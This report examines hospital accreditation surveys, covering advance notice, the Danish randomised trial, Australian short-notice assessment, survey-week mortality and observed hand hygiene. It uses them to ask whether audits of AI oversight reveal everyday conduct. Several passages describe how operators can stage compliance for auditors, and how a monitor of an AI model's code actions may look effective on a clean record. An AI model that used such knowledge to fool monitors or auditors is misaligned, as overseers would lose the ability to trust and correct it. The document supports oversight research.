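# Survey-day readiness and whether AI audits show everyday oversight

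## How a hospital survey works and what an audit of AI oversight has to show

Hospital accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that a hospital meets a set of standards. The body reaches that finding through a survey, which in this field means an on-site inspection, not a questionnaire. Hospitals prepare for surveys, and researchers have measured how this preparation and the inspectors' presence affect what the inspectors see.

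That research helps in judging a newer kind of inspection, the audit of AI oversight. Organisations that build or use AI systems assign people and software to check what the systems do and to step in when something goes wrong. Outside auditors now examine this oversight. If an auditor reads an organisation's policies, visits on an agreed date, finds everything in order and passes it, what do outsiders know about the other days of the year?

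### Accreditation and Medicare payment

Most American hospitals depend on income from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires hospitals to meet health and safety rules called the Conditions of Participation. A hospital that breaks them risks losing its Medicare agreement. Hospitals can show compliance in two ways, according to a notice on hospital accreditation (CMS, 2025). A hospital can submit to regular surveys by a state agency, or it can voluntarily obtain accreditation from a private body that CMS has approved, in which case CMS deems it to have met the federal rules.

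Nine approved accreditors survey more than 9,000 Medicare providers, according to *CMS' accreditation overhaul* (2026) in the trade publication Becker's. They typically charge the providers a fee. The largest is the Joint Commission, a private non-profit whose current approval for hospitals runs to July 2030.

Federal rules require a new survey within 36 months. The Joint Commission's *On-site Survey Process Fact Sheet* gives a window of 18 to 36 months after the previous full survey, and the organisation's 2026 documents still refer to the "triennial" survey. The usual interval is narrower, at 32 to 36 months across accreditors, according to the preamble to CMS's rule on supervising accreditors, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (2026). A hospital that has reached its 32nd month without a visit can therefore expect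 one within about four months. Some facilities told CMS that they could guess the timing more closely because their accreditor came in the same week or month of every cycle, or sent a query about payment or a change of address shortly before arriving.

Hospital surveys are unannounced, with a few exceptions, but until recently some accreditors gave up to 60 minutes' warning on the morning of the visit. In *Preparing for Your Next Survey*, an older guide for behavioural health organisations, the Joint Commission promised to post survey dates online by about 7:30 a.m. and let organisations name dates to avoid. Morrissey (2025) reports in *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360* that the Joint Commission has since dropped these blackout dates. From June 2027, the CMS rule will forbid all accreditors from giving any notice before surveyors arrive.

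The Joint Commission also rewrote its standards for January 2026, under the name Accreditation 360. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the number of standards and elements fell from 1,551 to 774. It says the Joint Commission mostly merged requirements into broader ones rather than abolishing them. According to the trade journalist Alyx Arnett, surveyors work as they did before.

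### The survey, step by step

The 2026 edition of the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* describes the survey visit. Before they travel, surveyors read the hospital's application, website and performance data, along with reports of earlier surveys and complaint investigations, and draw up a preliminary plan. They arrive no earlier than 7:45 a.m. on the first day and show their badges, and staff check the surveyors' names and photographs on a secure website. The hospital then takes them to a room that serves as their base and gives them documents, including a floor plan, the infection control plan and a list of all current inpatients with room, diagnosis, admission date and physician.

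At the opening conference, the surveyors explain their plan for the survey to the hospital's leaders. The leaders describe how they govern the hospital and track its performance.

Surveyors review documents throughout the visit, including policies, patients' records, minutes of leadership meetings, personnel files, staffing records and maintenance logs. For some subjects, such as infections, they also review data from the past 12 months. The Joint Commission's hospital requirements prohibit falsification, which includes redrafting or deleting a document's content. A hospital may add an explanation if it dates the addition and supplies the original. These rules cover records altered for the surveyors, but not a checklist that staff filled in truthfully and only started using the month before the survey window opened.

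The main method is the tracer, in which a surveyor follows one patient's care through the departments that provided it. If the patient is recovering from an operation, the surveyor reads her chart on the ward, looking for the assessment before surgery, her signed consent, the operative report and the anaesthesia notes. With her permission, the surveyor watches a nurse change her dressing, and asks the patient in private what she understood before she consented and what she knows about going home. The surveyor also questions the nurses and other staff who treated her. If the chart records an explanation that the patient says she never had, the surveyor asks the staff about it, so a forged or careless entry is more likely to be caught than if the surveyor had read only the chart.

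The sample must include at least 10 percent of the average daily number of inpatients, and no fewer than 30 patients. In general hospitals with 20 or fewer inpatients, it may be as small as 20 records. It must include at least one patient from every nursing unit. Surveyors choose patients by visiting each unit and asking staff to help identify suitable ones, not by drawing them at random. They prefer "open" records, those of patients still in the hospital, because they can compare the record with the patient. They use closed records to establish past practice or how often a fault occurred.

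Interviews with staff are short and begin with those closest to the patient. The guide gives a model question, "If you smelled smoke, what would you do?" A good answer shows that a nurse knows the procedure, but not that she would follow it at four in the morning with two colleagues off sick. Surveyors have limited means to find that out. They may visit on evenings, nights and weekends, but the Joint Commission does not do this routinely, and such visits never come before the opening conference.

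Each morning after the first, the surveyors tell the hospital what they noticed the day before. At the end of the survey, they record each breach as a "requirement for improvement" and place it on a grid according to how likely it is to cause harm (low, moderate or high) and how widespread it is (limited, pattern or widespread). The grid is a visual aid and does not affect the accreditation decision. A hospital without findings is accredited from the day after the survey. Any other hospital must first submit a report with acceptable evidence that it has corrected the breaches. Surveyors return to check serious breaches of the federal conditions; for lesser breaches, the decision depends on what the hospital submits.

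### How hospitals prepare

Some of the preparation is logistical. The Joint Commission asks hospitals to decide in advance who will greet the surveyors, whom the front desk will call, who will escort the surveyors, and who will help them navigate the electronic health record.

Hospitals also rehearse with mock surveys, in which people who know the standards walk through the hospital as surveyors would and report what they would cite. Ashley Carlucci, chief nurse executive of Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh, told Becker's that her network sends in its own quality and regulatory staff from other sites because people stop noticing faults in a place they walk through every day. Ballad Health in Tennessee hires outside experts, some of them former surveyors. Hospitals can also assess themselves with Joint Commission Resources' *2026 Hospital Compliance Assessment Workbook*. Some accreditors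 have sold mock surveys to the hospitals they accredit. From June 2027, CMS will bar them from doing so before a first survey and in the 12 months before a repeat survey.

Hospitals' messages to their staff reflect the survey calendar. Yale New Haven Hospital's *The window is now open* told employees that surveyors could come at any time from 1 September. In *Preparing for the Joint Commission*, Stefanacci, the chief medical officer at Kaweah Health in California, told doctors to expect a five-day survey and promised them an email and a telephone call when it began.

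Hospital leaders tend to describe their aim as constant readiness, and CMS likewise expects facilities to comply at all times, so that the survey date makes no difference. CMS makes surprise visits because, it argues, a facility with warning may repaint, clear its corridors, refuse leave or call staff back in, and go over medical records again. These are examples of staged compliance, meaning conduct or records that an organisation puts in order for an inspection and does not keep up afterwards. An organisation that can do this well has survey-day readiness, the ability to show compliance while inspectors are present, whatever happens on other days.

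Some preparation brings lasting improvements and is not just staging. Alan Levine, Ballad's chief executive, compares mock surveys to emergency drills. A hospital that finds and repairs a broken alarm during a mock survey is safer for years. The Joint Commission (2026) has also moved towards support between surveys, offering hospitals that are 6 to 24 months past their last survey an optional eight-hour visit to discuss whether corrections have lasted. On survey day, however, a lasting repair and a temporary one look alike to the surveyor.

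### Two forms of AI oversight

AI oversight takes place in organisations that use AI systems and in the companies that build them. In an emergency department, for example, an AI tool might read vital signs and laboratory results and recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician must accept or reject each recommendation before anyone acts on it. She is the reviewer, the person who must check the system's outputs and can change or stop them. The hospital is the operator, the organisation whose oversight an auditor would examine. In July 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI to write guidance on responsible AI use and set up a certification programme (Joint Commission, 2025).

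Suppose a developer lets its own models write and run code on the company's computers. A monitoring program checks the record of each model's actions and flags suspicious ones, and an engineer reviews the flags and can halt the model. Here the developer is the operator and the engineer is the reviewer. The people the safeguard protects may be far away and may not know the monitoring exists.

The two settings have little in common technically, but in both, protection comes from many small acts of attention, nearly all of them on days when no auditor is in the building. The physician may read the chart before accepting a recommendation, or she may click "accept" because the last fifty were fine. The engineer may investigate a flag or close it to empty the queue.

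### Design, implementation and operating effectiveness

Auditors of company accounts and of information security distinguish between a safeguard's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness. The design is sound if the safeguard would prevent or catch the error if people carried it out as written. The safeguard is implemented if it exists and people use it. To judge operating effectiveness, auditors ask whether it worked throughout a period, how consistently, and who carried it out. Technology firms commission security reports known as SOC 2 for their customers. A "Type 1" report covers the safeguards as they stood on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers their operation over a period of months.

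In the sepsis example, the design is poor if the software lets a physician accept a recommendation without opening the patient's chart. An auditor can see that from the specification. To check that the design has been implemented, the auditor may only need to watch one physician handle one case. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor needs cases from the whole period, including nights, holidays and weeks when many of the staff were ill.

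A hospital survey mixes evidence of design, implementation and operation. Policy manuals show design. Tracers of current patients are strong evidence of implementation. They are also somewhat weaker evidence of operation, because they cover care given before the surveyors arrived, which is much of the care in an open chart. Closed records and 12-month data reach furthest back, but the surveyor has only documents and can no longer ask the patient. Direct observation lets surveyors see care and ask about it, but a five-day survey in a three-year cycle covers fewer than one day in 200.

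### From documents to outcomes

To make a claim about safety from an audit, the auditor infers that good documents mean good conduct on the day of the visit, that good conduct that day means good conduct on ordinary days, and that good conduct on ordinary days leads to good outcomes.

Documents can mislead an auditor about conduct when staff have a good policy but do not follow it or have never read it. Tracers are well suited to exposing this because the surveyor compares the policy with a nurse's work and a patient's care. Staff can also work carefully but keep untidy paperwork, so an audit confined to documents may underrate a good operator.

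Two effects can make what inspectors see during a visit differ from what happens on ordinary days. The preparation effect is the change caused by staff knowing about the visit beforehand. The observation effect is the change in staff conduct caused by the inspectors' presence, with or without notice. A surprise visit reduces the preparation effect but not the observation effect. For example, a physician who had no warning of an audit can still decide to open the chart because the auditor is beside her. The size of each effect has to be measured, and researchers have had the most practice doing this in hospitals.

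Good conduct every day can still leave outcomes poor. A physician may study each recommendation and still protect no one, because she cannot tell a wrong one from a right one. Good outcomes are also ambiguous evidence of good oversight. The Joint Commission's standards include rules on the latches of doors to rooms that hold flammable materials, and a hospital that has had no fire in ten years cannot judge its latches by that record. Likewise, if the developer's models attempted nothing harmful during the audit period, the record will be clean whether or not the monitor works.

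## What advance notice changes

Advance notice lets a hospital stage only what it can prepare before the surveyors arrive. A manager can clear a corridor in an hour and rearrange a roster in a day. Briefing a whole ward on the medication policy may take a week, because night staff and part-timers have to hear it too. Checking six months of patient records for missing signatures takes longer, and replacing a faulty ventilation system can take a year. With 24 hours' warning, a hospital can choose who is on duty for the survey, but it can't fix the ventilation in time.

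Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* that hospitals may put their most compliant staff on shift, plan the timetable to avoid weak areas, distract surveyors from faults and build friendly relations with them. Hospitals need to know the date to change the roster, but they can still distract and befriend surveyors during a surprise visit. In *Accounting for failure*, an article on health regulation in England, an informant described "the Queen Mother approach", in which hospitals rolled out the red carpet for inspectors and sent people who were "a bit smelly" on leave for the day.

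Preparing for an announced survey can take up much of the staff's time. At two hospitals in Queensland, the staff responsible for accreditation paperwork estimated that they spent 30 to 40 percent of their time on this work in the final month, as Uren, Vidakovic and colleagues (2019) report in *Short-notice (48 hours) ACCREDITATION trial in Australia*. Preparation can also improve a hospital's quality measures, at least for a while. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes a hospital whose measures climbed steeply before its survey. Immediately afterwards, seven measures fell significantly and two rose, although some of the earlier improvement lasted.

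The operator of an AI system has similar options. With a week's notice, the hospital with the sepsis tool could roster its most careful physicians and remind everyone to open the chart before accepting a recommendation. The developer could clear its backlog of unreviewed flags. But if nobody kept records of last year's reviews, neither organisation could produce truthful ones in a week.

Food inspections in Finland suggest that notice matters most for faults that staff can fix quickly. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared 2,929 planned inspections made with notice and 828 made without it. Inspectors found faults serious enough to impair food safety or mislead customers in 6.7 percent of the announced inspections and 16.4 percent of the unannounced ones. Without notice, such faults were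 nine times as common in the hygiene of storage areas, which staff can clean in a morning, and about twice as common in the plants' own sampling and testing, which has to go on all year.

Inspectors did not choose at random which plants to warn, and they may have made unannounced visits to the plants they trusted least. That could explain why the unannounced inspections went worse overall, but it is a weaker explanation for why the gap was so much wider for storage than for testing.

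### The Danish trial

The only large randomised comparison of announced and unannounced hospital surveys comes from Denmark. Public hospitals there had a full survey every three years and another visit about halfway between, all on dates they knew beforehand. Doctors complained that preparing took time away from patients, and critics said surveyors saw an "arranged reality". The Danish Institute for Quality and Accreditation in Healthcare (IKAS), which ran the surveys, paid for a trial to help it decide whether to stop announcing them. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) report the results in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*.

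IKAS invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. Ten were already due for a mid-cycle visit and accepted the trial survey instead. The other 13 volunteered for an extra survey. The researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones, balancing the groups by type of hospital.

They also had to hide the difference between the groups, since a hospital that expected an unannounced survey might have prepared for it. *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), the trial's protocol, explains the method. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, which normally comes straight after the inspection, so all 23 expected the surveyors just before that meeting. In the announced group, the surveyors came when expected, and the hospital heard about practical arrangements,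 such as finding staff to assist them, a week beforehand. In the unannounced group, they came about three months early.

Each team consisted of a doctor and a nurse from outside the hospital's region. They spent two days on tracers and reported to the managers on the third. They checked 113 of the 473 indicators in the national programme, and 102 of the 113 concerned whether staff had put a guideline into practice. For most indicators, the surveyors chose one of four grades, from "consistent implementation" to "failure of implementation". A few indicators had only those two grades. Nine surveyors produced 16,202 usable ratings, about 700 per hospital.

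| Ratings | Unannounced (12 hospitals) | Announced (11 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Short of consistent implementation, all indicators | 340 of 8,519 (4.0%) | 271 of 7,683 (3.5%) |
| Short of consistent implementation, six critical safety standards | 53 of 2,046 (2.6%) | 35 of 1,844 (1.9%) |
| "Failure of implementation", indicators with four grades | 103 of 8,056 (1.3%) | 65 of 7,261 (0.9%) |

After adjustment for the mix of indicators, shortfalls were 0.6 percentage points more common in the unannounced group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more. The P value was 0.54, meaning that if notice made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The groups did not differ significantly on the six critical safety standards either. On two further critical standards, including the treatment of cardiac arrest,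 every hospital had a perfect score.

Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced surveys were no more effective than announced ones at detecting quality problems in Danish hospitals, and Denmark kept its announced surveys. The American patient safety site AHRQ PSNet reported the conclusion in one paragraph in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), but omitted the conditions under which the hospitals had taken part.

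### How far the null result reaches

The trial is good evidence against a large effect in the hospitals it studied. Its designers had expected surprise visits to double the shortfalls, from 5 to 10 percent of ratings, and the interval excludes a rise of five points. Because the trial assigned surprise visits at random, a difference in quality between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. Ehlers and colleagues also point out that Denmark monitors its hospitals more closely than most rich countries, so they were not surprised that both groups did well. If Danish hospitals were good on ordinary days, they had little need to stage good care for an announced survey, and the survey gave a fair picture of them.

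However, nearly everything passed in both groups, so a small difference in percentage points can be a large proportional difference in shortfalls. A rise of 2.5 points from 3.5 percent would mean about 70 percent more shortfalls. The data are compatible with a rise that large, and also with a fall of more than a third. The worst grade was about 40 percent more common in the unannounced group, but the researchers did not test that difference separately, and one or two poor hospitals could have produced it.

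Ratings from the same hospital were also much more alike than the researchers had planned for, with a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01, so 700 ratings from one hospital carried less information than they had expected. The confidence interval accounts for this, but it is based on only 23 hospitals, and 22 of the 100 resampling runs used to calculate it failed to produce an estimate.

More seriously, the hospitals had little reason to stage anything. IKAS normally published each hospital's accreditation status online, but for the trial it agreed to keep the results private and not let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers in the announced group had no formal incentive to prepare and may have chosen to do nothing, especially as many people in Danish hospitals already resented the paperwork. The researchers had heard rumours that this had happened but could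 not confirm them.

The researchers doubt that many hospitals held back from preparing, because politicians took a close interest in survey results and because they thought hospitals could probably have held back only by agreement across a region. The second reason is weak, since a manager can decide not to cancel leave or run a mock survey without anyone's agreement. The protocol had already warned, while the analysis was still under way, that the trial would underestimate the effect of surprise if the announced hospitals did not prepare. The trial compared ratings and did not measure preparation, so it cannot distinguish hospitals that prepared to no effect from hospitals that never prepared.

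Both groups also knew that a survey was coming. The unannounced hospitals thought they had about three months left, and may already have updated their policies and started training staff. The trial therefore tested what hospitals gain from the last three months of preparation, not from notice as a whole. Those months should include the most intense preparation, if Danish hospitals prepare as the two in Queensland did.

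When winning a contract or keeping a licence depends on an AI audit, the operator has a much stronger reason to prepare than the Danish hospitals had. The trial therefore offers little reassurance about announced audits of that kind.

### Evidence from other inspections

An earlier pilot in Australia suggested the opposite. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) covered 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices that had volunteered for a survey at two days' notice. The usual notice was four months for the healthcare organisations and a year for the practices. Surveyors assessed the healthcare organisations on 15 of 45 criteria and the practices on 48 of 174 indicators. The researchers compared the ratings with those from each organisation's last announced survey.

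The two sets of ratings were similar overall. But in both programmes more organisations would have fallen below the accreditation threshold at short notice, and they did worse on clinical standards in particular. Simonsen and colleagues report a P value of 0.044 for the lower ratings, just under the usual limit for statistical significance.

This pilot had one advantage over the Danish trial, because its announced surveys were real ones with accreditation at stake, but it was much weaker in other respects. It had no control group, and each organisation's two surveys took place at different times, so care may have changed in between for reasons unrelated to notice. The surveyors had special training for the short-notice visits and may have marked more strictly, and the organisations may have made less effort for a pilot. In *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a review for the Australian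 government's standards body, Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues (2017) call the design questionable and the sample too small for reliable conclusions. Hinchcliff was also an author of the pilot.

*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) found that surprise visits to nursing homes did not reveal more or different risks, but did give inspectors better insight into the quality of care. There was also some evidence that they reduced the burden on the homes. Klerks and her co-authors recommend announced inspections for assessing how a home is organised and whether it has the preconditions for good care. An auditor of AI oversight could divide the work in the same way, scheduling visits to ask about policies and lines of responsibility and arriving unannounced to watch reviewers at work.

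A study of American childcare centres suggests that notice matters more for poor organisations than for good ones. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues, Fiene (1996) compared a surprise inspection of randomly sampled centres with an announced one from the previous six months. Good centres did about equally well both times, but poor centres did worse when the inspectors came unannounced. Chance alone would tend to make the poor centres' results improve, because a centre with an unusually bad result usually does somewhat better the next time. If hospitals behave the same way, a trial would be least likely to find an effect in a sample made up almost entirely of good hospitals, as in Denmark.

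Some people defend advance notice because preparation can improve care. *Increasing the options for reducing adverse events* quotes the health department of Victoria, Australia, which favoured agreed dates because they let hospitals check and improve their systems before the visit. Another respondent objected to surprise visits because hospitals could take up to 12 months to assess themselves. These are reasons to give hospitals a deadline, but they do not show that what surveyors see at the deadline is typical of the rest of the year.

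### Australia's change to short notice

Hinchcliff and colleagues considered announced surveys indispensable because hospitals need time to assemble evidence about how they are organised. They suggested adding short-notice visits, particularly for hospitals that had done badly. Australia has since moved much further towards short-notice visits.

The two Queensland hospitals, Logan and Beaudesert, tested the new method between August 2017 and December 2018. Surveyors made four visits, each at 48 hours' notice and each covering a few of the national standards, and the hospitals passed every time. Staff who prepared the accreditation evidence told Uren and colleagues that this took an average of 21 percent of their working week under the old system, and 10 and then 6 percent under the new one.

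Staff were less sure that the results had become more accurate. In the final questionnaire, 17 of 31 thought the results reflected everyday care about as well as before, 10 thought better and 4 thought worse. Only a minority of eligible staff responded, and the hospitals' own employees conducted the study. The hospitals had also spent three years preparing before they applied to take part, so they may have been unusually low-risk candidates.

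From January 2019, any Australian hospital could choose to be assessed at short notice. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, the government body responsible for the national hospital standards, set out the scheme in its *Fact Sheet 6*. Accrediting agencies gave 48 hours' notice and, according to the 2020 edition, told the hospital which standards they would assess, so staff knew which ones to prepare for.

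Short notice became compulsory for all hospitals and day surgery centres in July 2023. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Fact sheet 17* (2024) sets the notice at 24 hours for most hospitals and 48 hours for remote ones. Where assessors need permission to enter, as in prisons and some Aboriginal communities, the notice is two to four weeks. Assessors now check all applicable standards in a single visit.

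The Commission's web page *Short notice assessments* defines "24 hours" as one full working day. If a hospital is notified on Monday, the assessors arrive on Wednesday, and if it is notified on Friday, they arrive on Tuesday. That is enough time to change a roster or tidy a ward, and a small unit may have time to brief everyone.

Other rules make staging harder, however much notice a hospital gets. Assessors spend at least 75 percent of their time in clinical areas, generally without an escort. They ask for documents the hospital produces in its normal work rather than ones written for the assessment, which partly addresses the objection that hospitals need months to assemble evidence.

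However, a hospital with shortcomings at the first visit has 60 working days to correct them before a final assessment, which is announced. For example, assessors visited Albury Wodonga Health, on the border of New South Wales and Victoria, at short notice in November 2025. The service's *Short Notice Accreditation Assessment* (2026) reports that they found one requirement unmet and asked for improvements in several areas, including healthcare records, staff training and infection control. The service ran an improvement programme before its final assessment in February 2026. The November findings are therefore a better guide to ordinary days there than the final outcome.

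Research has not yet shown whether the move to short-notice assessment gives a truer picture of hospitals. A 2024 review by Scanlan, Flenady and Judd, *Impact of short-notice accreditation assessments on hospitals' patient safety and quality culture*, screened 3,317 records and found five relevant studies, but none of the five measured the effect of short notice on a hospital's safety culture. In April 2026, Scanlan and colleagues published a plan to study one Queensland health service, with a 331-bed and a 36-bed hospital, before and after its first short-notice assessment. They will compare safety indicators from the 12 months before the visit with the six months after it, and survey and interview staff. The study includes no hospitals that remain on announced surveys, so it will be hard to separate the effect of short notice from other changes over the same period.

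### How organisations foresee unannounced visits

Even an unannounced visit is rarely a complete surprise, because inspectors follow rules about when they come. Late in its cycle, an American hospital can narrow the date to a few months. Hinchcliff and colleagues report that Accreditation Canada has used a three-month window in which a survey may come without notice. According to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, the Dutch health inspectorate usually arrives unannounced, but it tells providers beforehand that it will make surprise visits on a particular theme in the coming months. A Dutch hospital that hears of visits about operating theatre hygiene can improve hygiene in its theatres and change nothing else.

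Hospitals can also use the Australian rules to predict when assessors will come. Each accreditation cycle lasts three years, and the assessment must begin at least four months before the cycle ends. A hospital that has heard nothing by the 30th month therefore knows that assessors will come within the next two. Since hospitals normally have one assessment per cycle, a hospital assessed in the third month can expect no further short-notice visit for 33 months. It would be rational for a hospital to prepare carefully when an assessment is imminent and to relax its standards after an early one. The relaxed period may matter more to patients because it lasts longer.

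Blackout dates give a hospital less information about when an assessment will happen. An Australian hospital can exclude up to 20 working days per cycle if it shows that an assessment on those days would directly affect patients or that patients would be unavailable. A three-year cycle has roughly 750 working days, so even excluding all 20 barely narrows the possible dates. A hospital could still hide regular staff shortages by excluding the weeks when they occur.

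Some American accreditors have given an hour's warning, which is enough time to move equipment out of a corridor and telephone the ward managers, but not to repair a year of records. The first places surveyors visit come closest to a surprise inspection, because those visited later have more time to prepare. In a five-day survey that begins on Monday, a ward visited on Thursday has had three days' warning, which is more than Australian hospitals generally get before assessors arrive.

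People can also leak the date. Australia requires accrediting agencies to keep assessment dates confidential. Some American laws go further and punish leaks. The Social Security Act sets a civil penalty of up to $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for telling a nursing home when its regular survey will take place. It also requires the federal government to review whether each state's scheduling reveals survey dates in advance. The Occupational Safety and Health Act makes unauthorised advance notice of a workplace safety inspection a crime, with a fine and up to six months in prison.

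Such penalties may deter an inspector from tipping off a friend, but they don't stop a manager from predicting a visit by counting the months since the last one or noticing a routine request that always comes shortly before. An auditor of AI oversight who has to ask the operator for a login, a signed confidentiality agreement or an export of the review records gives the same kind of warning, even if the auditor keeps the date secret.

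## What changes while inspectors are present

Even an unannounced survey is subject to the observation effect, because staff know surveyors are in the building as soon as they arrive. The Danish trial could not measure this effect, since surveyors visited both groups of hospitals.

To measure what changes while inspectors are present, researchers have to know what staff do when nobody is inspecting them. Inspectors can't observe this, so researchers have used Medicare records, patients' files, payrolls and data from electronic hand sanitiser dispensers.

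### Deaths in survey weeks

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted while Joint Commission surveyors were on site with patients admitted up to three weeks before or after. The data came from Medicare records for 1,984 hospitals surveyed between 2008 and 2012, and covered 244,787 admissions in survey weeks and 1,462,339 in the surrounding weeks. The main outcome was death within 30 days of admission.

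| Hospitals | 30-day mortality, survey weeks | 30-day mortality, surrounding weeks | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points (0.01 to 0.22) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74) |

The comparison resembles an experiment because the surveys were unannounced, so nobody chose which group a patient was in. Patients in the two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures. The surrounding weeks averaged about 243,700 admissions each, nearly the same as the survey weeks, so hospitals do not seem to have turned patients away while the surveyors were there.

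If care in survey weeks had been like care in other weeks, about 294 more patients would have died (confidence interval about 24 to 539). This estimate applies the adjusted difference of 0.12 percent to 244,787 admissions. The difference is one death in roughly 830 admissions, which no single hospital could have noticed in its own figures.

A difference this small could be due to chance. To see how large a drop tends to appear by chance, Barnett and colleagues randomly reshuffled the survey dates, so that most hospitals were paired with a week when no surveyor had come. They calculated the change in mortality for these false survey weeks and repeated the process 1,000 times. The drop in the real survey weeks was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes in the false ones.

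Reshuffling can't rule out another cause that coincided with the real surveys, such as the old system of blackout dates. If hospitals used it to avoid surveys in weeks when they expected to be short of staff, survey weeks would have been slightly better than average even without surveyors. A slow improvement in care would not explain the results, however, because mortality fell at the start of the survey week and returned to its earlier level when the week ended.

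The timing also helps to separate the effect of observation from the effect of preparation. Hospitals late in their cycle were probably already preparing in the three weeks before the surveyors came. The comparison includes those weeks, so the fall in mortality once the surveyors arrived was in addition to anything preparation had already achieved.

The true effect may be somewhat larger than the estimate. The study counts a patient admitted a few days before the survey as unobserved, although she could still be in hospital when it began and receive some of her care under observation. A patient admitted on the last day of a survey is counted as observed, even though she received most of her care after the surveyors had left. Both cases narrow the measured gap between the two groups.

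The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported an estimate, based on the larger drop in teaching hospitals, that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up the same vigilance all year. That figure is uncertain. If it rests on the adjusted difference of 0.38 points, the confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 280 to 7,000 deaths. The estimate also assumes that staff could sustain one week's vigilance for the whole year.

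### Why fewer patients died

Nobody knows what staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, in deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, in two standard measures of patient safety, or in the length of patients' stays. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the research, reports a small reduction in preventable complications after surgery. That is compatible with the published result if the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of these events are much rarer than death within 30 days, so a change of one or two percent would be hard to detect.

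The researchers' explanation is that clinicians pay closer attention when they are being watched. Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police officer. Jena told Miller that the survey could just as easily have made care worse by distracting staff, because a hospital treats the inspectors' arrival as "an enormous fire drill".

The result could be due to extra staff as well as extra attention. Once surveyors are on site, a manager can cancel meetings, ask senior doctors to stay on the wards and call people in from leave. Medicare's admission records would not show these changes. The survey-week effect therefore combines individual clinicians' reactions with whatever the hospital organised after the surveyors arrived, and an AI audit would be vulnerable to both kinds of change.

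AcademyHealth, an American organisation for health services research, notes that the study is observational and covers only Medicare patients, whose average age was about 73. But it considers a causal link more likely than in most observational research because the survey dates were close to random.

Better care under observation is not deceit. The survival was real, and surveyors who reported good care in those weeks were accurate, but it would be a mistake to assume they had seen a typical week. Barnett and colleagues compared deaths, not survey ratings, so the study does not show how much better the ratings were than they would have been in an ordinary week. Staff could change much of what they do without affecting who dies within a month.

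### Hand hygiene with and without an observer

Hand hygiene gives a more direct view of conduct. Hospitals usually measure it by sending a trained observer to the ward to count how often staff clean their hands when they should. Electronic dispensers and sensors can count hand cleaning when no observer is there. Researchers in this field call the effect of being observed the Hawthorne effect.

Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, studied two organ transplant wards in a Canadian hospital over eight months. An electronic location system recorded the time of each hand-hygiene event. In hallways where staff could see an auditor, the rate was about three times as high as when no auditor was visible, and it rose only after the auditors arrived. The increase occurred only within sight of the auditor, so a general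 improvement on the ward could not explain it.

Srigley and colleagues counted how often people cleaned their hands, but not how often they should have, so a threefold rise in events does not mean that compliance tripled. Some staff may have cleaned their hands more often than the rules require, or used a hallway dispenser instead of one beside the bed.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The electronic system's sensors detected both hand hygiene and the occasions that called for it, so the system could measure compliance without an observer. While human observers were present, they recorded 64.7 percent compliance and the system recorded 70.6 percent. With no observer present, the system recorded 40.3 percent, or 10,642 of 26,421 occasions. The sensors ran day and night, so part of the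 gap may come from differences between shifts.

The most detailed evidence on how quickly staff change their behavior comes from a German intensive care unit with eight two-bed rooms. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, recorded every use of the unit's dispensers over Wi-Fi for six weeks. On ten mornings, a trained student openly watched staff in two of the rooms for two and a half hours. Staff followed 70 percent of the hand-hygiene rules while being watched.

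The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during these sessions, compared with 2.6 in the same rooms at the same time on other days. Use rose as soon as the observer started and returned to its usual level as soon as the observer left. The rate in adjacent rooms was 3.1, which may mean the effect spread a little, although a test of the busiest hour showed no clear difference between those rooms and the watched ones.

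Rahe and colleagues conclude that true compliance was about 53 percent, based on a 24 percent reduction from the watched level. But a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a reduction of one third, which would put true compliance nearer 47 percent. Both figures assume that patients needed the same amount of care on watched and unwatched mornings.

The results also depended on who was observing. A hygiene specialist well known on the unit had recorded rates of 80 to 85 percent over the years, while the student recorded 70 percent. An auditor with the power to withdraw a licence may provoke a stronger reaction than either, though nobody tested that here.

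These staff had recently had extra training, and their behaviour under observation showed that they knew the rules, so Rahe and colleagues doubt that more training would help. The dispensers had been recording for months before the study, but this had not kept hand hygiene at the level seen under observation. They logged the room and the time but not the person.

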